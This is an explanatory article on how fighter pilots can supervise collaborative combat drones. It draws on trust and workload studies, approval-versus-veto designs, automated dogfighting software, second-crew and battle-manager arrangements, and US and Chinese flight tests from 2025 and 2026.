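Even when a drone flies itself, the pilot has to judge what it reports. Its sensors detect objects, which the cockpit displays as tracks, and its software may propose what to do about them. The pilot must decide whether a track is a missile site or a decoy, and whether a proposal makes sense. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, has warned of "drowning people in the data" (Trevithick, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, 2026).

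### One confidence score from four drones

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025), at the simulation and training company CAE USA, studied how people handle good and bad advice from drones. Their participants were 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours and 50 years of age, and 14 people with little or no flying experience.

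Each participant flew four missions against air defences in an F-16 training simulator, with four CCAs and a tablet mounted in the cockpit. A mission lasted up to 15 minutes and had five tracks, each either a real target or a decoy. The software combined the four drones' sensor readings into one confidence score per track, and participants were to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack. They could also open each drone's own reading to check the combined score. After they attacked or dismissed a track, a message showed whether they had been right.

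Every mission included fishing boats. In two missions, some of the boats turned hostile, and participants had to steer around the areas where the boats could detect them. This secondary task was meant to raise workload.

| Mission | Hostile boats | Advice on the five tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Three wrong, then two right |
| 2 | Yes | All right |
| 3 | No | Three right, then two wrong |
| 4 | No | All wrong |

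The paper gives conflicting sequences for missions 3 and 4, and the table follows the version in its analysis.

A panel on the tablet let participants rate their trust from 1 to 5 at any time, and it blinked if they had not done so for 45 seconds. Trust averaged 3.82 in missions 2 and 3, where the advice was good or started well, and 2.37 in missions 1 and 4 (p < 0.01). The blinking prompts may have taken some of the participants' attention, since there could be 20 in a 15-minute mission, four times the number of tracks.

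Participants also identified tracks much more accurately in missions 2 and 3 (p < 0.01). The option to open the individual readings therefore did not fully protect them from bad advice. Scielzo and Lin do not report how often participants opened the readings, so participants may not have looked at them, or may have looked and still been unable to tell that the advice was bad.

The hostile boats had little clear effect on workload or results, and Scielzo and Lin suspected that they were too easy to avoid. The missions with boats also had better advice, with seven of ten recommendations right, compared with three of ten in the missions without boats. If bad advice makes a mission harder, this difference could have hidden the extra work of avoiding the boats.

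In Mission 1, which combined hostile boats with bad early advice, participants who reported a higher workload identified fewer tracks correctly (r = -0.45) and followed fewer recommendations (r = -0.51). The other missions showed no such correlations. Rejecting advice may have forced these participants to do more checking, or people who were already struggling may have done worse at everything.

The immediate feedback is the least realistic part of the experiment. In combat, a pilot may not find out for several minutes whether a dismissed track was a decoy, or may never know. Pilots would then have much less evidence for judging the advice, so their trust might follow its quality less closely than the ratings in this study did.

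### When the first advice is bad

Scielzo and Lin conclude that the first few recommendations set participants' trust for the whole mission. Trust was not significantly higher in mission 1, where the advice improved, than in mission 4, where it was always wrong. But the first three of the five recommendations were also the majority, so participants may have been judging the system on its overall record.

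An earlier CAE experiment separates these explanations better. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023), 28 people directed search-and-rescue drones from a desk after a simulated tornado. The software suggested flight paths whose quality alternated between good and poor every three minutes, so each 12-minute mission had equal periods of both and only the order differed. When a mission began with poor suggestions, participants rejected significantly more of the good ones (p < 0.05).

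If this carries over to a fighter, one bad report early in a mission could lead the pilot to reject sound proposals from the drones later, or to spend extra time confirming them. Only 15 of the 28 participants said they noticed the quality varied, so people may not realise their first impression is affecting their decisions.

Participants usually checked suggestions before deciding on them. Of 841 sets of suggestions, they opened 81 per cent, accepted or rejected 14 per cent without looking, and ignored 4 per cent. Hartzler and colleagues thought the checking rate was high because the workload was low. They warned that overload could force people to accept suggestions unread even when they did not trust them. However, when participants decided without looking, they rejected about four in five sets. A busy pilot who did the same would reject good suggestions along with bad ones.

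### Forty-five minutes of practice

Practice can make each check faster and more accurate. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) tested this at the French air and space force academy with 40 military aircrew, whose average age was 24.

The participants wore a virtual reality headset and flew a fighter low over the terrain, following its contours, for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds, a flash and a sound announced a request from a drone. The cockpit then displayed an image of a target and a reference object, with a short statement about where one was relative to the other. Participants had ten seconds to answer "correct" or "incorrect". The image had its own orientation, so they had to work out directions in it while flying on a different heading.

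After the first flight, 18 of them practised on an ordinary computer for about 45 minutes. They answered 160 requests without flying, and after each one the computer showed them whether they were right, with a compass to help them see why. The other 22 did not practise. Everyone flew again 24 hours later.

| Measure | Trained, before | Trained, after | Untrained, before | Untrained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
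| Errors | 48% | 25% | 51% | 43% |
| Mean response time | 7.5 s | 6.0 s | 7.9 s | 7.1 s |
| Workload (short NASA-TLX) | 14.0 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 13.2 |

The trained group improved significantly more in both errors (p = 0.009) and response time (p = 0.002). Half of the statements were true, so guessing would produce a 50 per cent error rate. On the first flight, participants spent more than seven seconds on each request and did no better than that. Requiring a person to approve a proposal is a poor safeguard if they are only as accurate as guessing. Even after training, a quarter of the answers were wrong.

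Workload fell by similar amounts in both groups, with no sign that training made a difference (p = 0.57). Hurault and colleagues attribute the fall to familiarity with the simulator and suggest that the questionnaire measured the demands of the whole flight.

The time spent on requests supports that explanation. Ten requests at 7.5 seconds each took 75 seconds of a 15-minute flight, or about 8 per cent. After training they took 60 seconds, and a saving of 15 seconds is too small to stand out in one rating of the whole flight. The study was also so small that it could have missed a modest difference in workload.

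On the second flight, the untrained group made nearly twice as many errors as the trained group but rated their workload only slightly higher. A workload rating therefore cannot show whether a pilot is checking proposals well. An air force that compared cockpit designs by NASA-TLX workload ratings alone could pick one in which pilots feel comfortable but approve the wrong targets.

The faster answers do not prove that trained pilots could supervise more drones either. Hurault and colleagues don't report how well participants flew, so we don't know whether they used the time saved to fly better. Participants also practiced exactly the kind of question they were tested on, and the second flight was only a day later. Judging whether a vehicle is a missile launcher or a school bus would need different practice.

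### How proposals fill a minute

The time a pilot spends on checks depends on three quantities:

share of time = drones × proposals per drone per minute × seconds per check / 60

Suppose that each drone sends one proposal a minute and that each check takes six seconds, as it did for the trained aircrew. Checking the proposals from four drones then takes 24 seconds of every minute, or 40 per cent of the pilot's time.

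Flying, using the radio and operating the pilot's own weapons also take time. Cummings and Mitchell give 70 per cent busy time as the point where performance suffers. If these other tasks take half the pilot's time, staying below that point leaves up to 20 per cent for checking. That is 12 seconds a minute, enough to check two proposals.

| Set-up | Proposals reaching the pilot per minute | Seconds per check | Share of time |
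|---|---|---|---|
| Four drones, pilot without practice | 4 | 7.5 | 50% |
| Four drones, trained pilot | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Two drones, trained pilot | 2 | 6 | 20% |
| Four drones, less urgent half filtered out | 2 | 6 | 20% |
| Four drones, reports on the same object merged | 1 | 8 | 13% |
| Eight drones in two areas, reports merged | 2 | 8 | 27% |

The last two rows assume that each group of four drones is watching the same objects and that a merged report takes slightly longer to read. Merging saves more time than removing two drones. Eight drones with merged reports take less of the pilot's time than four with separate reports, but still more than the 20 per cent available.

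Merging the drones' reports works because the pilot judges objects instead of messages. A fifth drone watching the same missile site therefore adds no new decision, though a drone that finds ten new objects still adds ten. The CAE tablet combined the reports into one score per track, so a mission with five tracks and four drones required five readings instead of a possible 20.

These rates are assumptions, and proposals were far less frequent in both experiments. Participants in Hurault and colleagues' experiment received one every 90 seconds, and those in the F-16 simulator received five in up to 15 minutes. At six seconds each, five checks take only 3 per cent of a 15-minute mission, which may be another reason workload barely changed in the F-16 study.

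People may give each drone less attention as the number of drones grows. Hartzler and colleagues' participants interacted with each drone about 8.6 times per mission when they had four, but only 5.4 times when they had eight. Doubling the drones raised the total number of interactions by only a quarter, from about 34 to 43. Participants found 91 per cent of the survivors with four drones and 83 per cent with eight, but the search area had also nearly doubled, so the extra drones may not have caused the drop.

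The sum also leaves out the time vehicles spend waiting for the operator's attention. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports an experiment with 74 participants in which vehicles waited longer when operators were busier. A pilot near the limit would therefore be slower to notice a new proposal and have less time to check it.

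Proposals may also arrive together. If four arrive at once and each takes six seconds to answer, the pilot finishes them after 6, 12, 18 and 24 seconds. Under Hurault and colleagues' ten-second limit, the pilot would answer only the first in time.

### Approving, vetoing and not looking

The other three lapse or wait if the software needs the pilot's approval, but go ahead unchecked if it acts unless the pilot vetoes them.

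Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, reviewed experiments in which operators either had to approve the software's decisions or could veto them. In one series, requiring approval gave the best performance and situation awareness with up to four drones, while in another, a veto improved performance. They warn that having to approve everything can saturate the operator, while a veto encourages people to rely on the software without checking it.

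Operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system could veto an engagement, but the system still shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three people. The operators had about 15 seconds to stop an engagement, their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training. If a pilot had to check four simultaneous proposals from drones and needed six seconds for each, they could check only two in 15 seconds.

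Requiring operators to approve a plan does not guarantee that they check it. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues with four, six and eight armed drones, in which operators could accept a proposed plan, reject it or submit their own. The proposals were usually right, and operators began accepting them automatically, so the drones struck more non-targets when they had more autonomy. The final design limited each operator to four drones.

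Pilots who accept proposals without checking them also appear to have a low workload. If a pilot presses "accept" after one second, four proposals a minute take less than 7 per cent of the time. This could look like skill in a test that records only workload and response time, so researchers also need to include some wrong proposals and count how many the pilot accepts.

### What a filter can hide

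In *Developing the Human Machine Teaming (HMT) Ecosystem*, MacAllister, Nicolas and colleagues (2023) propose a cockpit that shows pilots only what they need in each phase of a mission, with cues to each drone's current and planned actions. The team includes engineers at General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and the software company EpiSci, and an Air Force test commander. They argue that managing large amounts of information quickly leads to task saturation, but they do not report a test of the display.

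A filter saves time by rejecting some objects before the pilot checks them, and it will reject some wrongly. Suppose drones report 40 objects, of which 8 are missile sites and 32 are decoys. A filter lets through 7 of the sites and 4 of the decoys. The pilot takes six seconds per check and misjudges one object in four, like the trained aircrew.

| Result | All reports shown | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
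| Objects to check | 40 | 11 |
| Time spent checking | 240 s | 66 s |
| Decoys mistaken for missile sites | 8 | 1 |
| Missile sites missed, on average | 2 | 2.75 |

The filter saves almost three minutes and prevents seven attacks on decoys, but the pilot's side misses more missile sites. A pilot who wrongly dismisses a site has at least seen something there, and can look again or keep away from it. But if the filter removes a site, the pilot sees an empty patch on the map and may take it for a safe route.

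How strict the filter should be depends on whether it is worse to show a false track or hide a real one. A pilot choosing targets for a few remaining missiles might want only the most certain tracks, whereas a pilot choosing a route home needs to see the doubtful ones too. MacAllister and colleagues suggest filtering by mission phase, which could adjust the strictness automatically. But the software would have to identify the phase correctly, and it is most likely to fail when the mission departs from the plan.

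Merging also hides disagreement between the drones. If the software averages their confidence, four readings of 82 per cent produce a score of 82, and so do three readings of 97 and one of 37, so the pilot cannot tell from the score whether there is a disagreement to investigate. The low reading might come from a faulty sensor, or from the only drone close enough to see that the launcher is a plywood decoy.

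Opening all four drones' readings for every object would use up the time that merging saves. At three seconds per reading, it would lengthen an eight-second check to 20 seconds, so checking one object a minute would take a third of the pilot's time instead of 13 per cent. If the software marked the tracks on which the drones disagreed, and the pilot opened the readings only for those, the average check would take 10.4 seconds if one track in five were marked. That is about 17 per cent of the pilot's time, within the 20 per cent available.

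## Automating the pilot's own aircraft or giving the drones to someone else

A pilot who spends half of every minute flying, fighting and talking on the radio has little time left to supervise drones, however capable they are. An air force could free some of that time by letting software fly the fighter. It could also put a second person in charge of the drones, or send them ahead with orders they can carry out without a fighter pilot's supervision.

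### Software that fights in the pilot's place

An ordinary autopilot holds a heading and an altitude, which is little help in a dogfight, a close fight in which both aircraft manoeuvre within sight of each other. In 2019, DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to develop software that could fly a fighter through one. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the software would handle the dogfight while the pilot concentrated on wider battle management, which could include directing drones.

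In December 2022, the software flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, with a safety pilot on board. It behaved somewhat differently than in simulations, but DARPA reported no major problems. The X-62A later flew dogfights, and according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, the pilots never had to use their safety switch. Aerospace America describes about six more flights that tested AI agents at evading missiles in the same jet. A crew of two took off by hand, chose a scenario and an agent on a tablet, and handed over control.

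Software can therefore fly a real fighter through some of the moments when a pilot has the least attention to spare. But the crews on those flights were there to watch the software, and a pilot who was also directing drones would have to look away from it much of the time.

### Watching the software neither too much nor too little

The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory studied this problem in flight. It flies two-seat L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that record pilots' physiological responses. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with nine pilots and nine live-flight scenarios. The pilots worked on a "mission manager" task while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their own jet in a dogfight.

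The researchers looked for signs of trust that they could measure during the flight, and checked them against the pilots' own ratings. They used three:

- whether the pilot disengaged the agent
- how much the pilot cross-checked what it was doing
- the pilot's workload, estimated in real time

These signs don't show whether the pilot's trust was justified, and Highland and colleagues left it to later work to distinguish appropriate trust from too much or too little.

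In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (Lyons, Highland and colleagues, 2022), a human pilot flew dogfights by following a software agent's directions. Six students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School took part, and ratings of how appropriate the agent's behaviour was varied with the difficulty of the opponent. A pilot who had learned to trust the software in one kind of fight might therefore have to check it more or less closely in another.

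*An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022), a master's thesis at Iowa, examined when the pilot's workload rises and falls while software flies the jet. The possible causes included the distance between the jet and the enemy aircraft, their relative positions, the number of other tasks and the information on the displays. Distance and position would be especially useful predictors because the fighter can measure them. For example, if workload rose as the enemy came closer, the cockpit could hold back the drones' routine reports until the aircraft had separated.

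Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested an "attention calibration system" meant to help pilots divide their attention between an autonomous agent controlling the aircraft and their other work. During live manoeuvres, participants did combat tasks other than flying while the experimenters simulated the agent. They did this with and without the system, and the researchers measured gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system on, participants performed better, trusted the agent more and had a lower workload.

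This supports giving pilots help with monitoring, but it does not show whether pilots who trusted the agent more would still notice a dangerous mistake. It also does not show how much work the automation itself saves. Measuring that would require the same pilots to do the same tasks while flying by hand.

A hypothetical example shows why the amount of monitoring matters. Suppose each drone needs 15 seconds of attention in every 75, or 20 per cent of the pilot's time, and the pilot should be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time.

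| How the pilot handles the fighter | Time spent on the fighter | Time left for drones | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies it by hand | 50% | 20% | 1 |
| Watches the software almost constantly | 45% | 25% | 1 |
| Checks the software regularly | 20% | 50% | 2 |
| Never checks the software | 0% | 70% | 3 |

In this example, the software does not help a pilot who distrusts it. A pilot who does not monitor it can supervise the most drones, but would not notice if it flew the jet into danger.

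The pilot also still feels the aircraft's manoeuvres when software is flying. In a turn at five times the force of gravity, an arm feels five times as heavy, so a touchscreen becomes difficult to use. The pilot may also be less prepared for a turn that the software starts. Some of the time that automation frees would therefore be hard to use, at least for giving the drones orders by touch.

### A second person in the fighter

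Michael Atwood, a vice president at the drone maker General Atomics, has flown in a jet with a tablet for controlling a drone. In TWZ's report on a test of AI-flown L-29 jets, he recalls that it was "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons and think about the drone. In a two-seat fighter, the pilot could leave the drones to a weapons officer in the back.

The scores in Andrews's model of a pilot with three drones give a rough idea of how much this could reduce the pilot's workload. At peak workload, one pilot was doing four tasks at once. The table divides those tasks between two people, on the assumption that talking to each other adds as much to each person's workload as receiving a radio message.

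| Task | Pilot alone | Pilot with a second crew member | Second crew member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the surroundings | 11.2 | 11.2 | |
| Fly to a target | 22.6 | 22.6 | |
| Check whether a target has been destroyed | 17.2 | | 17.2 |
| Receive a radio message | 9.6 | | 9.6 |
| Talk to each other | | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Total | 60.6 | 43.4 | 36.4 |

The pilot's score falls below 47, the model's peak for a pilot with no drones. The two people together do more work than one did, because they have to coordinate. If they had to discuss every attack at length, the pilot's workload would fall less, and the pilot might miss other things while listening.

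China is the clearest example of a country promoting this arrangement, with its J-20S, a two-seat version of the J-20 stealth fighter. In *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A, J-20S* (Li, 2026), the military commentator Wang Mingliang describes a pilot in front who concentrates on flying and air combat, and an operator behind who can manage drone formations, assign targets and plan attacks on land and at sea. *中國全球首款雙座隱身戰機殲-20S擬指揮無人僚機改寫空戰* (吳, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, adds that the operator would give the drones tasks instead of steering them continuously.

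China showed the aircraft in a military parade in September 2025, but its use with drones is less certain. 吳 writes only that its drones are believed to include the GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone. Newdick (2026) reports in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* that in November 2026 China publicised the GJ-11 working with J-16 and J-20 fighters. The J-16 also has two seats, so its second crew member could have directed the drone, but this is an inference, as is the idea that a J-20S operator has done so in flight. The claim that the second seat reduces the pilot's workload is plausible, but it rests on the design, not on published measurements.

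The US Air Force cannot easily copy the arrangement with its current stealth fighters. *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the F-22 will be the first fighter to direct the service's CCAs. The F-22 has one seat, and the United States cancelled a two-seat version. 吳 cites lack of space as the obstacle to a two-seat F-35. The second person would therefore have to be outside the aircraft.

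### Battle managers in other aircraft

Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa tested one version of this in 2024, when a battle manager in an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29s (*Skunk Works® Demonstrates Airborne Battle Management of AI-Controlled Aircraft*, Lockheed Martin, 2024). The L-29s then worked together, using simulated sensors and weapons, to defeat two mock enemy jets.

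The battle manager sat in the back seat of the L-39 while someone else flew it. According to Aerospace Testing International, the battle manager gave orders like "Hawk One engage adversary number two", and the AI decided how to fly the attack and when to fire. The battle manager therefore mainly chose who attacked whom. In an earlier test, two L-29s had fought a pair of virtual opponents with no battle manager. Gabe Beard, who manages Lockheed Martin's tactical AI work, said they were still "crawling" in how people send commands to the AI, and had deliberately kept to single commands.

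Aerospace Testing International also credits the project's first trials, in 2023, with showing that AI could reduce fighter pilots' workload. But a scripted virtual fighter played the battle manager in those trials, so there was no person in that role whose workload the AI could have reduced. A person filled the role in the 2024 flights, but had no aircraft to fly and only two to direct.

Australia has tested a battle manager in a much larger aircraft, the E-7A Wedgetail, which uses radar to detect other aircraft at long range and directs friendly ones. Boeing (2025) announced in June that one operator aboard an E-7A had controlled two of its MQ-28 Ghost Bat drones in flight, and a simulated third, on a mission against an airborne target. Janes reports that Australia's Department of Defence confirmed the flight, the single operator and the two real drones.

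The trial showed that the radio links and software worked, and that one person could direct at least two real drones on that mission. Boeing published no workload figures. It planned further trials with the two-seat F/A-18F and the single-seat F-35. If crews flew the same mission from both fighters and from the E-7A, researchers could measure how much a second person helps and whether it matters where that person sits.

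In both demonstrations, the battle manager had only a few drones. In ordinary operations, one air battle manager helps several pilots at once, as a developer of AI systems explains in Defence Industry Europe's *Pentagon conducts first test of AI air battle manager with U.S. pilots*. Suppose four fighters bring two drones each, and every drone again needs 15 seconds of attention in every 75. Supervising all eight would take 160 per cent of one battle manager's time. Under the 70 per cent limit, each battle manager could supervise at most three drones, so the group would need three battle managers.

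One battle manager could handle all eight drones only if they required fewer decisions, for example because several shared one order. The developer's alternative is Starsage, an AI battle manager for each pilot. It would not need extra crew, but pilots would have to check its advice as well as the drones' reports.

A fighter pilot could also become the battle manager by staying back. Aerospace Testing International describes a future pilot who accompanies the drones to the edge of the battle, sends them in and circles away from the worst threats. This arrangement more than halved workload in Andrews's model and requires no second crew member. But the fighter contributes fewer of its own weapons, and the pilot still has to fly and fight if the enemy gets through.

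### Drones sent ahead without a fighter

Planners could go further and stop tying drones to particular fighters. *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024) describes a wargame held in July 2023 by the Mitchell Institute, a US research institute focused on air power. Three teams of Air Force and industry experts planned an air campaign to defend Taiwan. All three began by sending large numbers of CCAs to disrupt China's air defences, using them as decoys, jammers, sensors and weapon carriers.

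Some of the cheaper drones took off from islands with the help of rockets. F-15EX fighters and B-52 bombers launched others from beyond the range of the defences. The experts recommended developing ways for CCAs to work with other drones instead of always supporting a crewed aircraft, but they agreed that CCAs would not reduce the number of fighters the Air Force needed.

The pilot's workload depends mainly on what the drones do once they arrive. A decoy on a planned route may need no decisions after launch, so a hundred of them would add almost nothing to a pilot's work. An armed drone that meets an unexpected aircraft needs a person or software to decide whether to attack. The wargame teams chose aircraft and tactics but did not supervise the drones in real time, so their plans do not show how many people such an attack would need.

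Gunzinger and colleagues warn that independent drones would need more advanced and more expensive autonomy. Curtis Wilson of General Atomics, who took part in the wargame, argued in *Wargames Show CCA Could Have Huge Influence in a Pacific War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) that cheap, short-lived drones could use simpler AI than high-end ones. Both can be right, because flying a decoy route is easy to automate, while a group of armed drones that finds and attacks moving targets without a pilot's help needs much more capable software.

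The participants included General Atomics, one of five companies the Air Force had chosen to work on CCAs, and an executive from Kratos, another drone maker. The institute belongs to the Air & Space Forces Association and recommended buying CCAs in large numbers without cutting crewed aircraft. People who build drones may be more optimistic than others about how well the drones will work alone. These interests don't make the tactics wrong, and the three teams reached similar plans separately.

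### Crew, radio links and handovers

A second crew member can raise the number of drones per fighter without giving anyone more drones to supervise. If a pilot alone can handle two drones, a two-seat fighter needs four to match that number per person. An air force with plenty of crews but few fighters might still prefer two people with three drones to one person with two. An air force short of trained crews might not, particularly since losing the fighter would put two people at risk instead of one.

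The back-seat operator can talk to the pilot over the jet's intercom, which an enemy cannot jam, while a battle manager in another aircraft depends on radio. Haywood (2024), in *Skunk Works shows airborne battle management of AI pilots*, says the whole approach relies on passing data between aircraft and command posts. This can work over long distances. The US Navy has controlled an MQ-25A, an uncrewed refuelling aircraft, by satellite from a carrier more than 2,100 miles away, according to Singsit (2026), in *US Navy remotely controls MQ-25A from carrier via satellite*. Keeping such a link open while an enemy tries to jam it is harder.

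A nearby pilot's link to a drone is harder to jam than a distant battle manager's, because a radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 20 miles from the drone and the battle manager is 200 miles away, the battle manager's signal arrives 100 times weaker from the same kind of transmitter, and a jammer would need only a hundredth of the power to drown it out. A large aircraft can carry a stronger transmitter and a better antenna, and satellites offer another route, but the nearby pilot is still harder to cut off.

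But the nearby pilot may be too busy dodging a missile to answer the drones, even when the link between them works. The battle manager is less likely to be under attack at that moment, so an air force might want the battle manager to supervise the drones and the nearby pilot to take over if the battle manager's link fails.

This backup plan would hand the drones to the pilot at a bad time. Suppose jamming cuts off the battle manager while two drones are attacking. If the pilot needs 20 seconds per drone to find out where it is, what it is attacking and which weapons it has left, catching up takes 40 seconds. The pilot may have to do this with enemy aircraft close by, after leaving the drones to someone else for most of the mission.

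A confused handover could waste more time than a slow one. If the pilot and the battle manager each think the other is in charge of a drone, neither will notice that it needs help. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, even with a single operator, unnoticed problems caused far more waiting than queues did. If the pilot and the battle manager both think they are in charge of the drone, they may send it conflicting orders.

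Pilots who share an aircraft avoid this by saying aloud who has control and waiting for the other to confirm. A drone system could do the same by naming one controller for each drone and changing the name only when the new controller accepts. Nobody may be free to accept during an attack, so the drone would also need an order to follow in that case, such as finishing its current task and then returning to a safe area.

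## Flight tests with cockpit tablets, 2025 and 2026

The US Air Force plans to have F-22 pilots, who fly alone, direct its first CCAs. Since 2025, several fighter crews have tried controlling drones in flight, at least twice with a touchscreen tablet added to the cockpit. No workload scores from these flights appear to be public.

| When | Who gave the orders | Drones | Orders | Interface and data link |
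|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced July 2025 | F-16C pilot; F-15E crew of two | Two XQ-58As, probably shared | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| October 2025 | F-22 pilot | One MQ-20 | Fly a specific mission profile | Tablet; BANSHEE link |
| Reported June 2026 | F-35 | MQ-20 | Unclear | Bashi tablet; beyond-line-of-sight link |
| October 2026 | F-22 pilot | One YFQ-44A | High-level tactical orders | Unclear |

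### Two drones or four?

The first test took place at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida with the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a low-cost jet drone that stands in for a CCA. Reports differ on how many drones took part. Hodges (2025), in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, wrote that the F-16C and F-15E pilots each controlled two. Aviation News' *F-15E and F-16C Fighters Successfully Control Four XQ-58A Drones* (2025) gives the total as four. Air Force Times' *Fighter pilots integrate drones into air combat training* (2025) also reports that each pilot controlled two drones, but gives the total as only two.

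In 2026, an F-15 pilot from Eglin's 40th Flight Test Squadron told a conference panel that the two fighters had worked with two XQ-58s in a two-against-two fight beyond visual range. Aerospace America, which covered the panel, reported that Eglin operates two of these drones.

The accounts are consistent if there were two drones and the crews shared them or took turns, because each fighter could then have controlled two without four being in the air. The panel account gives no date, so the fight it describes could have been a later one. But the fighters and drones match, and Eglin Air Force Base's *Valkyrie test missions advance AF human-machine teaming* names the same squadron. The test is therefore evidence of at most two drones per crew, and of only one if each crew controlled a different drone.

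The main aim of the two-against-two fight was to study the pilot's workload and situation awareness while managing several autonomous aircraft as well as a fighter. The team drew recommendations for the cockpit from it, including how best to display what a drone is doing and what it will do next. Aerospace America does not list the recommendations, and the Air Force does not appear to have published the measurements behind them.

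Hodges described the flight as a step towards "reducing pilot workload while enhancing situational awareness", but gave no figures or comparison. A drone that accepts whole tasks should need less work than one steered by remote control, but a pilot with two such drones may not have less to do than a pilot with none. In Andrews's model, three drones raised the pilot's average workload by about a quarter.

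The F-15E carries a weapons officer as well as a pilot, while the F-16C pilot flies alone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Fighters Control Semi-Autonomous Drones in ‘Crucial’ Test* notes that the laboratory did not explain how either crew controlled the drones or which manoeuvres the aircraft flew. If the weapons officer gave the orders, the F-15E flight is a poor guide to what one pilot can manage. Separate results for the two fighters would show roughly how much work a second person takes over.

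### From stand-ins to real CCAs

On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 Avenger, an older uncrewed jet that General Atomics uses to test CCA software, over a military range in Nevada. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025), the pilot used a tablet connected to GRACE, a module that makes it easier to add new software to the F-22, and radios in both aircraft carried the messages over a data link called BANSHEE. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit* gives the date as 17 October and adds that the drone used General Atomics' own mission autonomy software.

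Lockheed Martin (2025) reported that the pilot ordered the drone to carry out "a specific mission profile". It called the interface "simple and intuitive". The companies paid for the flight and released few details of the mission. A preset profile may need only one order and some monitoring, so the test could have succeeded without keeping the pilot busy.

*Autonodyne's Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* (Singsit, 2026) describes a similar demonstration at Edwards Air Force Base in California. It used a different tablet and a data link that works beyond line of sight, so the two aircraft did not need a direct radio path between them. Such a link lets a pilot send a drone farther ahead. But the relay adds another possible point of failure, and a pilot who cannot see the drone depends entirely on the display.

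The Air Force's own CCAs flew beside crewed fighters in the summer of 2026, but the fighters did not control them until early October. The Aviationist's *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026) reports that an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. 曾 (2026), in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*, lists the organisations involved, including test units from two bases, a software engineering group, the F-22 programme office and the Experimental Operations Unit, which is preparing CCAs for service. An ordinary squadron pilot would not have that much specialist help.

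Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that in a November flight test, CCAs running Shield AI's Hivemind software flew in formation for the first time and used air combat tactics beyond visual range. This could reduce a pilot's workload, because drones that coordinate can act on one order as a group.

In early December, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, an exercise led from Eglin. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* calls it the CCAs' largest evaluation so far. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the Experimental Operations Unit, who said in September that CCAs would join stealth and older fighters in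 a combined attack for the first time. He expected their part to be small and hoped it would build pilots' trust in the drones. He also wanted to know whether the radio and the target-marking button worked properly.

The Air Force had not reported any results by the time the drones reached Florida, and the four drones at the exercise may have been divided among several pilots. But a large exercise should involve more radio traffic than a flight with one fighter and one drone, and in Andrews's model a radio message pushed the pilot's workload over the threshold.

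### One order on a tablet

The F-22's tablet let the pilot give the MQ-20 a task, change it and monitor the result, according to Army Recognition's *F-22 Stealth Fighter Controls MQ-20 Avenger Drone*. In a hypothetical example, a pilot uses a tablet like this to have a drone intercept an unknown aircraft:

1. Order: the pilot touches the drone's symbol, then the unknown aircraft, and selects "intercept". The fighter's radio sends the order.
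2. Acknowledgement: the drone's software checks its fuel and equipment, and replies that it will carry out the order or that it can't.
3. Status: the tablet shows the drone's position, its current action and its planned route. The pilot looks back at it from time to time.
4. Correction: if the drone goes the wrong way or the situation changes, the pilot cancels or changes the order, and the cycle starts again.

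A drone's acknowledgement can mean that it has received an order or that it will carry the order out. If the tablet shows the same tick for both, the pilot may look away from a drone that has received an order it cannot follow.

When a drone doesn't reply to an order, the pilot can't tell whether the order or only the reply was lost, and will probably send the order again. Repeating "intercept target 1" does no harm, but a drone that receives "turn left 45 degrees" twice may turn 90 degrees. On an unreliable link, ordering whole tasks is therefore safer as well as quicker.

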